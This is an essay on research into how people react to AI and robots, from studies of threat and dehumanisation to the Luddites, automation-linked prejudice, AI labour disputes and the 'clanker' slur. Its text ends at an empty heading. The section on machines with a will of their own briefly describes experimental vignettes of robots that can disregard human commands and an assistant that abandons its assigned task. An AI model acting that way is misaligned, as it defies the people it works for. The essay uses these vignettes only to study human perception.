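News about progress in AI might lead people to treat AI as a rival group. The psychologists Santoro and Monin tested people's reactions to such news in a series of studies published in 2023. In the main test, as described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that people think machines lack, such as personality, morality and relationships. Santoro and Monin call this the "AI effect". Social identity theory would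 predict it, because it holds that people look for comparisons that favor their own group. But the participants only changed their idea of what makes humans special, which is much milder than wanting to harm anything. Santoro and Monin leave open whether people will keep looking for new differences or get used to having a lot in common with machines.

The evidence that AI makes people identify more with humankind as a whole is weaker. In a survey of 806 Chinese adults, those with more hands-on experience of AI identified more strongly with all humanity, relative to their own nation, with a correlation of 0.30. Exposure to AI products showed no such link, and in a later survey of 981 people it was associated with slightly weaker identification. These are correlations, and cosmopolitan people may also be quicker to adopt new technology. A strong human identity is not necessarily a warning sign,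 since people who identify with all humanity tend to be less ethnocentric and to care more about human rights. *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced* explores whether robot workers might reduce prejudice between human groups.

### Machines with a will of their own

Before chatbots became common, researchers studying whether people felt threatened mostly used robots. Livingstone, Bartneck and colleagues found that people thought robots were more threatening after watching a video of an android that could supposedly outperform humans. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and told others that the robots could only obey. Those who believed the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as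 a greater threat, both to jobs, resources and safety and to human distinctiveness. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped to explain this opposition in the statistical analysis, but the threat to jobs, resources and safety was often the stronger factor.

*Robocalypse?* describes an experiment in which 163 German university students read about a robot with either high or low autonomy. Those who read about the more autonomous robot did not report a greater number of conflicting thoughts and feelings. They did say they felt more torn about it, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after a further control.

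A robot that can ignore commands is a safety concern, so fear of it is weak evidence of prejudice. News stories and films also tend to give intelligent machines both a will of their own and feelings, which makes it hard to know which of the two people are reacting to. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They defined autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel. They registered their hypotheses in advance, then ran four experiments with 2,702 American adults.

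All participants read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks up information. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing its maths. In the sentient version, it felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed contented long afterwards. The first experiment compared autonomous and non-autonomous versions of Corion, and the second compared sentient and non-sentient versions. The last two experiments used all four combinations of autonomy and sentience. All participants also read about Corion's working day, in which the boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped.

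Participants then used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate Corion's mental capacities, such as having feelings and thinking analytically. They also gave their views on AI in general: whether people should treat AIs with respect and avoid damaging them, whether fairness applies to AIs, whether AI may harm people, and whether governments should ban some advanced kinds.

The table gives the effect of each description as the difference between group averages in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. A dash marks a difference that was not statistically significant, although two such differences came close, for decent treatment in the second experiment and fairness in the third. The figures for the last two experiments are approximate conversions from other statistics that Pauketat and colleagues report.

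| Experiment | Description of Corion | Mind seen in Corion | Decent treatment of AIs | Fairness towards AIs | Harm from AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (254 people) | Autonomous | 1.47 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 | – |
| 2 (256 people) | Sentient | 2.14 | – | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 3 (741 people) | Autonomous | 0.82 | 0.22 | – | 0.24 | – |
| 3 (741 people) | Sentient | 2.49 | 0.41 | 0.26 | – | −0.15 |
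| 4 (1,451 people) | Autonomous | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.11 | – |
| 4 (1,451 people) | Sentient | 1.97 | 0.28 | 0.24 | – | – |

Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience raises moral consideration more than autonomy does, and that autonomy raises perceived threat more than sentience does. Moral consideration means treating an entity's interests as mattering in their own right. Both conclusions rest mainly on the third and fourth experiments, which tested the two descriptions side by side. Sentience raised moral consideration clearly more than autonomy did in the third experiment, but only slightly more in the fourth. In the first two experiments, autonomy had the larger effect on moral consideration, and sentience raised perceived threat about as much as autonomy did.

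One explanation for the change in perceived threat is that people assume a machine with feelings is also autonomous. Participants in the second experiment read nothing about Corion's autonomy, yet those who read that it was sentient rated it as far more autonomous (by 1.64 standard deviations). In the last two experiments, every participant read whether Corion was autonomous, and sentience no longer made AI seem more threatening. The third experiment also took place after the release of ChatGPT, and Pauketat and colleagues think the different news coverage may have affected the results.

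The effects on threat were small in all the experiments. In the first, autonomy raised the rating for harm by about half a point on a seven-point scale. In the fourth and largest, the effect was less than half as big as in the first, measured in standard deviations. Still, reading about only one assistant shifted participants' opinion of AI in general. The theory predicts that people will generalise in this way from one member of a group to all of them. A more charitable reading is that someone who learns that one AI system can set its own goals may reasonably conclude that others can, or soon will be able to.

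### Threat without the denial of mind

Participants who read that Corion was autonomous thought AI was more threatening, but they also thought the assistant had more of a mind and that AIs deserved better treatment. Perceived threat therefore rose while the denial of mind fell, although the theory links the two.

The prediction about denying mind partly holds. In both experiments that used all four combinations of autonomy and sentience, people showed the least moral consideration for AIs when Corion had neither. One of the statements they rated was that physically damaging AIs without their consent is wrong, which is fairly close to a question about harm. Seeing less mind in a machine therefore went with less objection to damaging it. But participants had just read that Corion had no feelings and no will of its own, so their low scores are not evidence of hostility in the way that low scores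 for an ethnic group would be.

The results are averages, so the people who felt more threatened may not have been the people who wanted AIs treated well. The story about the unfair boss could also have made participants more sympathetic to Corion than they would be to a chatbot on their phone. An enemy can be frightening because it has a mind, like the conspirator in Nazi propaganda, so a person could fear an AI system as a clever schemer. Even so, the results don't support the idea that feeling threatened by AI makes people see less mind in it.

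### The same video with a different label

A label saying only that AI made something gives readers much less information that could justify fear than a description of an AI system's abilities does. Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026), in *When the Source Is Artificial*, used such a label with 138 people, nearly all of them Italian and 79% of them women. Everyone watched a nine-second video of a basketball going into a hoop. Some saw a flawless video, which the researchers attributed either to OpenAI's video generator Sora or to a professional video maker. Others saw either a faulty AI version, in which the ball passed through the rim in an impossible way, or a faulty human version, which was shaky and pixelated.

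The researchers then asked participants how they felt about knowing who had made the video. On a seven-point scale, negative emotions averaged 2.65 when the maker was AI and 1.88 when it was a person. Participants also felt more strongly that AI threatens human identity and uniqueness when the maker was AI, at 4.20 against 3.53. The quality of the video made no significant difference to either measure. People therefore reacted to the source rather than to the mistakes, as the theory predicts if AI is an outgroup.

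But the label did not significantly affect perceived threats to jobs and resources, anxiety about dealing with AI, or whether people intended to use AI tools. Gabbiadini and colleagues did find an indirect path, in which negative emotions were associated with greater anxiety, and greater anxiety with weaker intentions to use AI. They measured all three in one sitting, so they could not establish which came first. Participants may also have been reacting partly to the conduct of AI companies, such as training their systems on other people's videos. And by asking directly about feelings towards the maker, the researchers may have drawn attention to something that viewers would otherwise have ignored.

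Only the symbolic threat increased, possibly because a video of a basketball gives people little reason to fear for their safety. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception*, a 2026 preprint, reports an online experiment on a more alarming subject. Its 170 American participants read either about social media platforms where AI agents talk to one another without people or about AI applications designed to serve people. The experiment took place shortly after the launch of Moltbook, an early AI-only platform. Those who read about the AI-only platforms saw AI as a greater threat to human existence and were more anxious about it in general than the other group.

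Heavy users of AI tools accounted for most of that effect. This makes it unlikely that the fear came simply from unfamiliarity with AI, and it is evidence against the idea that regular use stops people from seeing AI as a threat. However, the comparison group had read about AI helping people, which may have reassured them, so some of the difference could reflect reduced fear in that group rather than increased fear among those who read about the platforms.

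### From opinions to actions

These experiments recorded only opinions and feelings, whereas persecution requires people to act. Even among opinions, the link between perceived threat and support for hostile policies was uneven. In all four of Pauketat's experiments, people who thought AI was harmful were more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. Yet describing Corion as autonomous made AI seem more harmful without increasing support for bans. The effect may have been too small to detect. If autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations, and about half of that carried over to bans, support would have risen by at most 0.15 standard deviations, which samples of this size could easily miss. A cautious outlook on technology may also lead people both to fear AI and to want bans, without one causing the other.

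By contrast, Złotowski and colleagues found that autonomy increased opposition to research. Their robots could disobey people, whereas Corion only read about the weather, so their participants had a better reason to want the work stopped.

People's reactions to vignettes, which here are descriptions of invented machines, are a poor guide to what they would do. A person can agree on a slider that AI may harm future generations and then go back to using ChatGPT. Someone who thinks it is wrong to damage robots might still kick one that blocks the pavement. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that reactions to a vignette may not match reactions in real life. They also point out that people find it hard to imagine a machine that has feelings but no autonomy, which one of their four descriptions required. Vignettes also leave out most of the conditions that made persecution likely in the past,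 such as an angry crowd, debts falling due and a ruler willing to tolerate it. Researchers can observe behaviour directly by watching how people treat real robots in public places, though the harm there is usually to property.

### When machines seem to have feelings, people seem less human

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, tested whether a machine that seems emotional changes how people see other human beings. They included a choice with real consequences, and found a kind of dehumanisation that the theory of persecution does not anticipate. In their first study, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing to music or doing parkour (running and jumping over obstacles). On a seven-point scale, viewers of the dancing robot rated its agency, or ability to plan and act, at 4.30 and its capacity to feel at only 1.76. Parkour viewers rated it lower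 on both.

The participants then considered three plans for saving money or time at the expense of employees. One would replace factory workers' meals with shakes, another would house workers in tiny capsule rooms, and a third would track every movement of warehouse staff with a wristband. Support averaged 3.04 out of 7 among those who had watched the robot dance and 2.64 among those who had watched it do parkour.

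Kim and McGill explain this as assimilation, in which people judge two things as more alike once they start thinking of them together. On this account, when a machine seems emotional, people see it as slightly more human, but they also see people in general as slightly more like machines. A fourth study, with 280 participants, measured both effects. Some read an article saying that AI can understand and even "feel" emotions, and others read that it cannot really do so. They then rated AI and an ordinary person on a scale from 0 (a mindless object) to 100 (a fully developed human).

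| | Article said AI is emotionally capable | Article said AI is emotionally limited |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of AI | 41 | 27 |
| Rating of an ordinary person | 78 | 83 |
| Chose the Amazon gift card | 65% | 52% |

The last row records the choice with real consequences. Participants read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses, then chose whether to enter a draw for a $25 gift card from Amazon or one from Costco. Kim and McGill reasoned that people who saw others as less human would be less troubled by the workers' treatment. The result fits that explanation, but an enthusiastic article about AI may instead have made a technology company more attractive, whatever people thought of its employees.

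Feeling threatened does not seem to explain the effect. In the second study, which had 451 participants, Kim and McGill measured how threatened people felt by the robot, and controlling for this did not change the result. They also told some participants that Atlas had X-ray, infrared and thermal vision, which no human has. Among those who read about the ordinary robot, dehumanisation of people in general was higher after the dancing video than after the parkour video (3.32 against 2.99 out of 7). Among those who read about the robot with superhuman vision, it was lower after the dancing video (2.83 against 3.16). If people dehumanised others because machines made humans look inferior, the superhuman vision should have increased dehumanisation rather than reversing the effect. Comparing people with a machine that was clearly different from them made people seem more human.

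Dehumanisation also depended on the kind of ability the AI had. In a third study, 651 people read about an AI therapy program that responds to emotions, an AI program that makes complex medical diagnoses, or a simple program that summarises surveys. Only the therapy program increased dehumanisation, and the increase was small (3.12, compared with 2.92 for the diagnosis program and 2.86 for the survey program). The increase was mainly in mechanistic dehumanisation and occurred without any conflict between groups, which Haslam had thought possible.

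This can be reconciled with the AI effect, in which news about AI made people value human qualities more, because the two sets of researchers asked different questions. Santoro and Monin asked which qualities are essential to being human, while Kim and McGill asked how far people in general have such qualities. A person could come to believe that warmth is essential to being human and also that most people have little of it.

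Together, Pauketat's results and Kim and McGill's suggest that when a machine appears to have feelings, it may gain some moral consideration while people lose a little. In Kim and McGill's studies, the people who lost consideration were factory and warehouse workers, whom nobody had presented as a threat or a rival group. None of these experiments covered developers, so we don't know whether the same thing happens to them.

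## Job loss to machines and whom workers blame

Unlike the people who read about Corion, who had nothing at stake, workers who expect a machine to take over their jobs have a lot to lose. English textile workers are a recorded example of how people in that position may act.

### What the Luddites broke

The Luddites wrecked machinery in the Midlands and northern England, mainly between 1811 and 1816, and signed threatening letters with the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. In and around Nottinghamshire, most of them were framework knitters, who made stockings on a hand-powered frame invented more than two hundred years earlier. Many rented their frames from the hosiers who bought their work. They broke the frames of hosiers who cut the rates they paid for knitting, hired untrained workers or sold shoddy stockings sewn from wide pieces of cloth. They often spared the frames of hosiers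 who paid the accepted rates, even in the same village.

In Yorkshire the Luddites attacked newer machines. Many were croppers, highly skilled men who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, and their targets were the shearing frames and gig mills that threatened to replace them. In April 1812 a large party attacked Rawfolds Mill, where the owner, William Cartwright, was waiting with armed men. The defenders fatally wounded two attackers. Later that month four men ambushed and shot William Horsfall, a mill owner from Marsden who had installed shearing frames and had reportedly boasted that he would ride up to his saddle in Luddite blood. One of the four gave evidence against the other three, who were hanged in January 1813.

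Parliament had made breaking stocking frames a capital crime in March 1812, several weeks before the killing, despite a speech against the bill by Lord Byron. The government also deployed 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's forces in the Iberian Peninsula in 1808.

### The machine, the owner or the owner's conduct

In *The machine breakers*, Hobsbawm (1952) argued that historians had misread much of this violence as a blind revolt against progress. In his view, the Midlands Luddites had no particular hostility to machines and were practising "collective bargaining by riot", destroying whatever would cost an employer most until he gave way on wages. Looms and frames were not the only targets. In 1802 the shearmen of Wiltshire, who did the same work as the Yorkshire croppers, also burned the hayricks, barns and kennels of unpopular clothiers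 and cut down their trees.

Breaking machines was a practical tactic for workers who could not easily strike. Framework knitters worked alone or in small groups across many villages and had no strike fund. If they stopped work, an employer could find others to use their frames, unless the frames were broken. The tactic also got results. When weavers in the west of England rioted in 1726 and 1727, Parliament approved an agreement that gave them most of what they wanted in return for a perfunctory apology. Miners who burned pit machinery in Northumberland in the 1740s won a sizeable wage rise. When violence stops once the employer pays, that suggests the workers were angry about his conduct rather than at the machines.

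Even workers who opposed new machines distinguished between them. In Lancashire between 1778 and 1780, rioters spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer, which a family could use at home, and destroyed larger ones, which only a factory could use. Coalminers, who were known for rioting, accepted new techniques that did not change the standing of the men at the coalface.

Workers did not always blame machines. The silk weavers of Spitalfields in London rioted against labour-saving looms in 1675, against people who wore printed calico in 1719 and against immigrants who worked below the usual rate in 1736. In the 1760s they wrecked looms again because employers were cutting rates. Hobsbawm thought they were defending their jobs and customary standard of living throughout. Whom they blamed depended on where the latest danger seemed to come from.

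Hobsbawm wrote to defend the early labour movement, and his account fits Nottinghamshire better than Yorkshire, where the croppers did want to keep particular machines out. He also says little about how machine-breakers understood their own cause. The historian George Rudé used his phrase but, according to Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France*, gave more weight to the survival of traditional values. Symbolic threat may therefore also have contributed, since a cropper stood to lose a respected craft as well as his wages.

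Public tolerance also worked differently from the way it does in persecution, where a king might order the victims' expulsion. Local people excused the damage to machines and protected the attackers, while the national government firmly backed the owners. Nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, though many small masters must have known who had broken their frames. During the farm labourers' revolt of 1830, some farmers put their threshing machines outside for the crowd to destroy, and the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, rebuked magistrates for advising farmers to stop using the machines.

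Horsfall's murder shows why this is only partly reassuring. His killers chose him because he had installed the machines and taunted the people who opposed them. A conflict can therefore become deadly without the indiscriminate hatred that the theory of persecution predicts.

### Why people would rather lose their job to a robot

Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, found that most people prefer a worker to be replaced by another human rather than a robot only when the job is somebody else's. If people saw robots as an ordinary rival group, they should also prefer to lose their own job to a human, because losing it to a robot would feel like a defeat by the other side.

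*People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) describes research in which participants imagined a company replacing its staff with either new employees or robots. Some took the part of an observer, and others imagined being one of the employees who would lose their jobs. Among the observers, 67% preferred human replacements, compared with 40% of those who imagined losing their own jobs. Observers felt worse when robots replaced the staff, while people who imagined being replaced felt worse when another person took over. The project comprised 11 studies with about 2,000 people in Europe and North America, and the same pattern appeared among people who had recently become unemployed.

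Granulo and colleagues attribute the reversal to how people compare themselves with whoever replaces them. A worker who loses a job to a colleague may conclude that the colleague is better. People compare themselves less with robots, so losing a job to one hurts their self-esteem less. In Tajfel and Turner's terms, people in 2019 often did not see robots as a relevant comparison group.

Participants saw replacement by a robot as a greater threat to their economic future than replacement by a person, presumably because a robot can make a skill obsolete everywhere. Yet being replaced by a robot upset them less, which fits poorly with the prediction that those who feel most threatened will be the most hostile. Christoph Fuchs, one of the three researchers, suggested in the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) that workers'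 representatives might resist automation less strongly than they resist outsourcing.

The observers' preference for human replacements looks more like favouritism towards one's own species, but it may only be sympathy for whoever gets the job. The result for people's own jobs may also have weakened with time. In 2019 a translator could tell herself that a machine had no feel for language. Translators, illustrators and programmers now compete with systems that do well at the skills these workers take pride in, and Turner's arts students showed the most bias about skills of that kind. Workers have less reason to compare themselves in this way with a robot arm that packs boxes.

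### Robots and prejudice between people

Workers who do not blame the machine may blame someone else. Psychologists disagree about whether seeing robots as rivals unites people or turns them against one another.

Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray argue in *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced* that robots could reduce prejudice because the differences between a Christian and a Muslim look small next to the difference between either of them and a machine. Across six studies with 3,312 people, they tested whether drawing attention to robots reduces prejudice towards people of another race, religion, nationality or sexual orientation.

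In one experiment, 323 people read either that robots were taking more and more human jobs or that robots were a fad. Those who read that robots were taking jobs named fewer groups they would not want as neighbours (0.38 out of four on average, compared with 0.59). In another experiment, 729 people played the treasurer of an imaginary future community and divided bonuses, averaging about $100, among its workers. When the community was entirely human, Black workers received $4.67 less than white workers. When it also included robots, the gap fell to $1.29. The gap between Asian and white workers shrank too, but by too little to rule out chance.

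The evidence has weak points. One of the six studies only correlated anxiety about robots with anxiety about other groups, after subtracting each person's average rating, a procedure that can itself produce negative correlations. In an experiment with 599 people, those who rated a humanoid robot alongside human outgroups as a possible son-in-law, doctor or military commander rated the human groups nearly eight points higher on a 100-point scale than those who had not considered a robot. The comparison with a robot may have raised these ratings even if participants felt no more united with humankind. In the fifth study, people who had written about the growing robot workforce placed more human groups in the same category as themselves but were no less prejudiced overall.

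Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz reached the opposite conclusion in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, which reports 12 studies with 31,581 participants. Seven used surveys from the United States and Europe between 1986 and 2017. People who thought automation was worse for workers also had more negative attitudes to immigrants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*, this remained true after the researchers controlled for political ideology and for worries about inflation, unions and jobs moving abroad. Further studies linked the two attitudes through both realistic and symbolic threat.

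Most of that evidence is correlational, but the last study was an experiment about layoffs. Participants read about a company that wanted to cut costs, and chose what percentage of various kinds of workers it should dismiss. Some read that the company was restructuring, and others that it was adopting technology to automate tasks. Those who read about automation chose to dismiss a larger share of the immigrants. The immigrants had not caused the automation, so this comes close to scapegoating, at least in an imaginary company.

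In *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies*, Xu, Zhang and Yu (2024) also found that robots make people treat one another worse, in this case by making them less willing to help others. Their eight studies combined European survey data with questionnaires and experiments. In one experiment, 270 people watched videos of robots that either worked well or kept failing. Those who saw the capable robots agreed slightly less with statements such as "I want to help others" (5.20 out of 7, against 5.44). Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to collective anxiety, their term for worry about the future of humanity.

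The experiment that bears most directly on group identity had 400 participants. Each wrote down the initials of someone either inside or outside their own circle, then rated how important it was to help that person. Reading that robots would take human jobs lowered willingness to help the outsider, from 4.26 to 3.76 out of 7, but had no effect on willingness to help the insider. Participants asked for an insider may have named someone so close to them that no news article could have changed their answer. In a final study on a university campus, 161 people wrote letters of encouragement to poor children in remote areas. Those who had first written about threats from robots produced much shorter letters than those who had written about robots being helpful. This study measured actual behaviour, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for how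 participants perceived robots.

### What could reconcile the findings

Xu and colleagues suggest that Jackson's team made robots noticeable without making them threatening, but this cannot fully explain the different results, because Jackson's team also had people read that robots were taking jobs. Xu's team modelled its news articles on Jackson's and even included a headline about robots being a passing fad. These similar articles made Americans more tolerant of outgroups but made participants on a Chinese survey platform less willing to help an outsider. The difference may be partly cultural. It may also reflect what the studies asked, since helping a particular person takes time and approving of immigrants as neighbours does not.

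Jackson and colleagues offered another explanation, that people's reactions depend on what they think a robot is. A humanoid robot with a place in the community can look like a member of another group, and people then notice what they share with other humans. A self-checkout till looks like an economic change, and leaves shoppers and cashiers competing with one another as before. Contrary to their experimental results, their data from 37 countries showed that those that had automated fastest over 42 years had also seen the largest increases in explicit prejudice, partly because unemployment had risen.

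The opposite effects in these studies may depend mainly on whether somebody has to lose out. In the bonus game, everyone had a job and a basic salary, and the robots lived alongside people as near equals, whereas every participant in Gamez-Djokic and Waytz's layoff study had to choose people to dismiss. Robots might unite people while there is enough for everyone and divide them once jobs are scarce, as the Robbers Cave experiment would also suggest. None of these studies varied both scarcity and the presence of robots, so this remains a guess. The effects in both directions were also small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, and either could easily disappear in a real recession.

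Telling people about the risk of automation was not enough to redirect their blame from immigrants in three experiments by the political scientist Baobao Zhang. The experiments tested whether people blame immigrants because they do not know that automation is the cause. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that participants kept their views on immigration and trade even when the evidence showed that automation was by far the greater danger to jobs.

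Politics probably reinforces workers' tendency to blame immigrants and foreign trade for job losses. Candidates can promise a border wall or a tariff more easily than a ban on software that voters like using. When a survey asked Americans in 2016 to name the country's most important problem, only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. Drawing on a survey experiment about General Motors factory closures in the United States and Canada, Brutger and Guisinger (2021) argue that the reason news reports give for a closure changes whom the public holds responsible. If so, as employers and journalists increasingly attribute layoffs to AI, the public could shift blame towards AI companies.

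The most troubling possibility for the theory of persecution in this research is that automation makes people more hostile to immigrants, an identifiable minority with limited political protection. If so, the theory may predict how AI affects relations between human groups better than it predicts hostility to AI.

### Strikes, contracts and quiet refusal

Workers can also respond by organising. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh asked a representative sample of American workers how likely they thought they were to lose their jobs to robots or AI. More fearful workers were more likely to say they would join a union, retrain or change occupation. They were also more likely to hold populist attitudes and to support higher taxes and more government assistance. These are ordinary ways of seeking protection, though populist attitudes could lead to hostility toward rich technology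 companies as easily as toward immigrants.

Unions have been less passive about automation than Fuchs thought they might be. Video game performers in the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA struck for nearly eleven months, until June 2025, largely over AI. They mainly feared that game companies would use recordings of their voices and movements to create digital replicas without permission or fair pay. The contract that members ratified in July 2025 requires companies to obtain consent and disclose how they will use a replica, and it lets performers suspend their consent during a strike. The performers objected to the conduct of game companies and accepted terms that allow the technology.

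A dispute over the game Fortnite was narrower still. In May 2025 the union filed an unfair labour practice charge against a subsidiary of the game's maker, Epic Games, over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice. The union complained that the company had replaced the work of human performers without first bargaining over it. The family of the late actor James Earl Jones had agreed to the replica, and the union did not challenge their right to do so.

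Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts, who struck for three days in October 2024, sounded more as if they were defending humans as a group. Some carried placards with the message that machines don't feed families. But they addressed their demands to the shipping lines and port operators. The contract they ratified in February 2025 rules out full automation but allows some semi-automated equipment with staffing guarantees. As in the bargains Hobsbawm described, the union accepted some machines once it had secured the jobs.

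The actors' union denied a machine human qualities in September 2025, when it objected that Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "actress" promoted by a production company, had no life experience or emotion to draw on. In the same statement, the union complained that the program behind the character had learned from the work of countless performers without permission or payment. The statement combined a symbolic threat with a grievance about conduct, and only the grievance was open to negotiation. Artists who have no employer to bargain with have more often made such complaints online.

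Refusal to use AI is harder to measure than a strike, because people who avoid a tool at work have good reason to keep quiet about it. In a survey published in 2025 by the AI software company Writer, 31% of employees admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. This figure is not evidence of modern Luddism, because Writer counted refusing to use AI tools as sabotage, and someone may refuse a tool because it makes mistakes. Writer also sells businesses help with adopting AI, so it benefits from portraying resistance as a serious problem.

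Pollsters have more often asked workers how they feel than whom they hold responsible. In a Pew Research Center survey published in February 2025, 52% of American workers said they were worried about the future use of AI in the workplace, and 32% thought it would lead to fewer job opportunities for them in the long run. These answers don't show whom they would blame. A clerk who loses her job to software might blame her manager, the shareholders, the company that made the software or nobody in particular, especially because AI can cause harm for which no one person is clearly responsible, a problem the terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage calls an accountability gap.

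Workers who organise usually blame their employer, since the employer is the one who can sign a contract with them. When the employer also develops AI, some of its developers may take their side. In November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees, including engineers and warehouse staff, signed an open letter that criticised the company's rush to build AI and warned of damage to jobs, democracy and the climate. Warehouse staff would be unlikely to sign a letter with engineers if they saw everyone who builds technology as a single hostile group.

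## Slurs and physical attacks aimed at machines

Video game performers and dockworkers could bargain with the companies that employed them. Most people who resent AI have no company to bargain with, but they can insult a chatbot or kick a delivery robot. In the summer of 2025, "clanker" spread across social media as a slur for machines. Such abuse seems to target machines simply for being machines, so it looks more like persecution than a strike does. But persecution is supposed to involve denying the victims' humanity, which machines don't have.

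### How "clanker" spread

The writer William Tenn called film robots "clankers" in 1958, but Star Wars made the word popular. It appeared in the 2005 video game *Republic Commando* and then in the animated series *The Clone Wars*, whose heroes use it for enemy battle droids. Fans on a Star Wars forum later turned it into a running joke, according to Rolling Stone India's *How 'Clanker' Became the Internet's New Favorite Slur* (2025). The linguist Adam Aleksic told the magazine that the fans were clearly alluding to the n-word. In one picture, a droid hands out a "c-word pass", a play on the idea that a Black person can give a white friend permission to use a racial slur.

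The joke spread beyond the forum in 2025. NPR's *It's 2025, the year we decided we need a widespread slur* (2025) describes a popular July video in which a man and a woman shout "Clanker!" at a delivery robot as they drive past and demand that somebody get such things off the streets. People also used the word for ChatGPT and automated phone lines. They coined other slurs, such as "tin-skinned" and "wireback", which echoes a slur for Mexican immigrants, as well as insults for people who use AI. In late July, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, promoted a bill by promising callers that they would not have to talk to a clanker if they didn't want to. The bill would require call centres to disclose their use of automated agents and offer customers a human instead.

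Comedians filmed sketches set in a future where robots are second-class citizens. In one, which had more than 7.7 million views when NPR described it, a young Black man plays a father in 2044 whose daughter has brought home a robot boyfriend. He coughs "clanker" into his fist and orders the robot to stay away from her. Other sketches copied racial segregation in the American South more closely. The Daily Dot describes performers with heavy Southern accents who refuse to serve robots in restaurants, or dress as policemen and remove them from buses. Some sketches mention "Rosa Sparks" and "George Droid", after Rosa Parks, whom police arrested in 1955 for refusing to give up her bus seat, and George Floyd, whom a police officer murdered in 2020.

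Some viewers saw the parallel as a self-aware part of the joke, and others called it thinly veiled racism. One Black creator stopped making such sketches after viewers began calling him the slurs meant for imaginary robots.

### Can anyone dehumanise a machine?

Aleksic argues that slurs against robots are self-defeating. Slurs dehumanise their targets, so anyone who uses one on a machine must first treat it as human. People who say "clanker" therefore credit robots with more personality than they have, while trying to resist the idea that AI is becoming human.

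This describes the sketches well, because their jokes only work if the robot boyfriend can court someone and the robot passenger wants a seat. It describes Gallego's post less well, because the sentence would mean much the same with "answering machine" in place of "clanker". People have long used contemptuous words for bad products, such as "lemon" for an unreliable car, without thinking that cars have personalities. Axios, drawing on the work of the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg, argued that "clanker" is derogatory but not a slur, since it does nothing to keep a social group down.

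Some philosophers define dehumanisation by the harm it does. Mari Mikkola, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia gives as an example, thinks an act is dehumanising if it indefensibly sets back interests that humans widely share, such as staying alive, planning one's own life and having friends, in a way that injures the victim's standing as someone of value. A delivery robot is not known to have any such interests. Martha Nussbaum's list of ways to treat a person as an object includes owning her, using her as a tool and treating her as interchangeable with others. It is ordinary to treat a robot in all the ways on that list.

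Psychologists more often treat dehumanisation as a belief, and the belief that a robot is less than human is correct. The concept becomes informative only when researchers compare how much mind different people see in the same robot and check whether those who see less also treat it worse. Even then, the people who see the least mind may just know the most about how the robot works, whereas people who dehumanise other humans are always wrong about the facts.

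Dehumanisation can also happen in a story. The audience of a sketch pretends that robots are persons, then watches a bigot treat them as less than persons. The sketch copies the treatment of real people, though its victims are fictional.

### The paradox of dehumanisation

Persecutors often call their victims vermin and then treat them in ways that make sense only for human beings. Philosophers call this the paradox of dehumanisation. Lynch mobs in the United States frequently claimed to be bringing guilty men to justice, and the Nazis humiliated Jews in public before killing them. Harriet Over noted that traitors have to be human, and the philosopher Kate Manne argues that the same is true of enemies, rivals and usurpers.

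Manne, Over and Paul Bloom think that calling people vermin is mostly metaphor, and that those who do it know they are attacking humans. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith thinks that persecutors hold two contradictory beliefs. They learn from propaganda that their victims are subhuman, but still see them as people when they look at their faces. This contradiction makes the victims seem uncanny, and monstrous if they also seem threatening. Maria Kronfeldner thinks the paradox disappears once we distinguish between treating people as less than human, thinking of them that way and depicting them that way, since a persecutor can do one without the others.

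It is strange that people resent and blame robots, though calling a robot subhuman needs no explanation. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who was kicking a delivery robot when a passer-by, Jag Gonzalez, tried to stop him. The man crouched to look into the robot's LED eyes, told it "You suck" and kicked it again. People also swear at printers, but they rarely address them face to face.

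Smith's explanation may suit robots better than human victims. The man in Los Angeles presumably knew that he was kicking an appliance, but it had been built with something like eyes, and he spoke to them. Some evidence suggests that a human appearance makes people uneasy about robots. In *The Public's Perception of Humanlike Robots* (2017), Strait, Aguillon and colleagues analysed comments under 24 YouTube videos of robots, from Honda's Asimo, which looks like an astronaut in a helmet, to androids that closely resemble people. Commenters expressed more aversion to the androids. However, delivery robots look like picnic coolers on wheels, so uncanniness can explain little of the abuse they get. Kronfeldner's distinction is more useful for "clanker", because someone can depict robots as a despised race in a sketch without believing that they are one or ever harming a robot.

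### Contempt, play or anger at the owner

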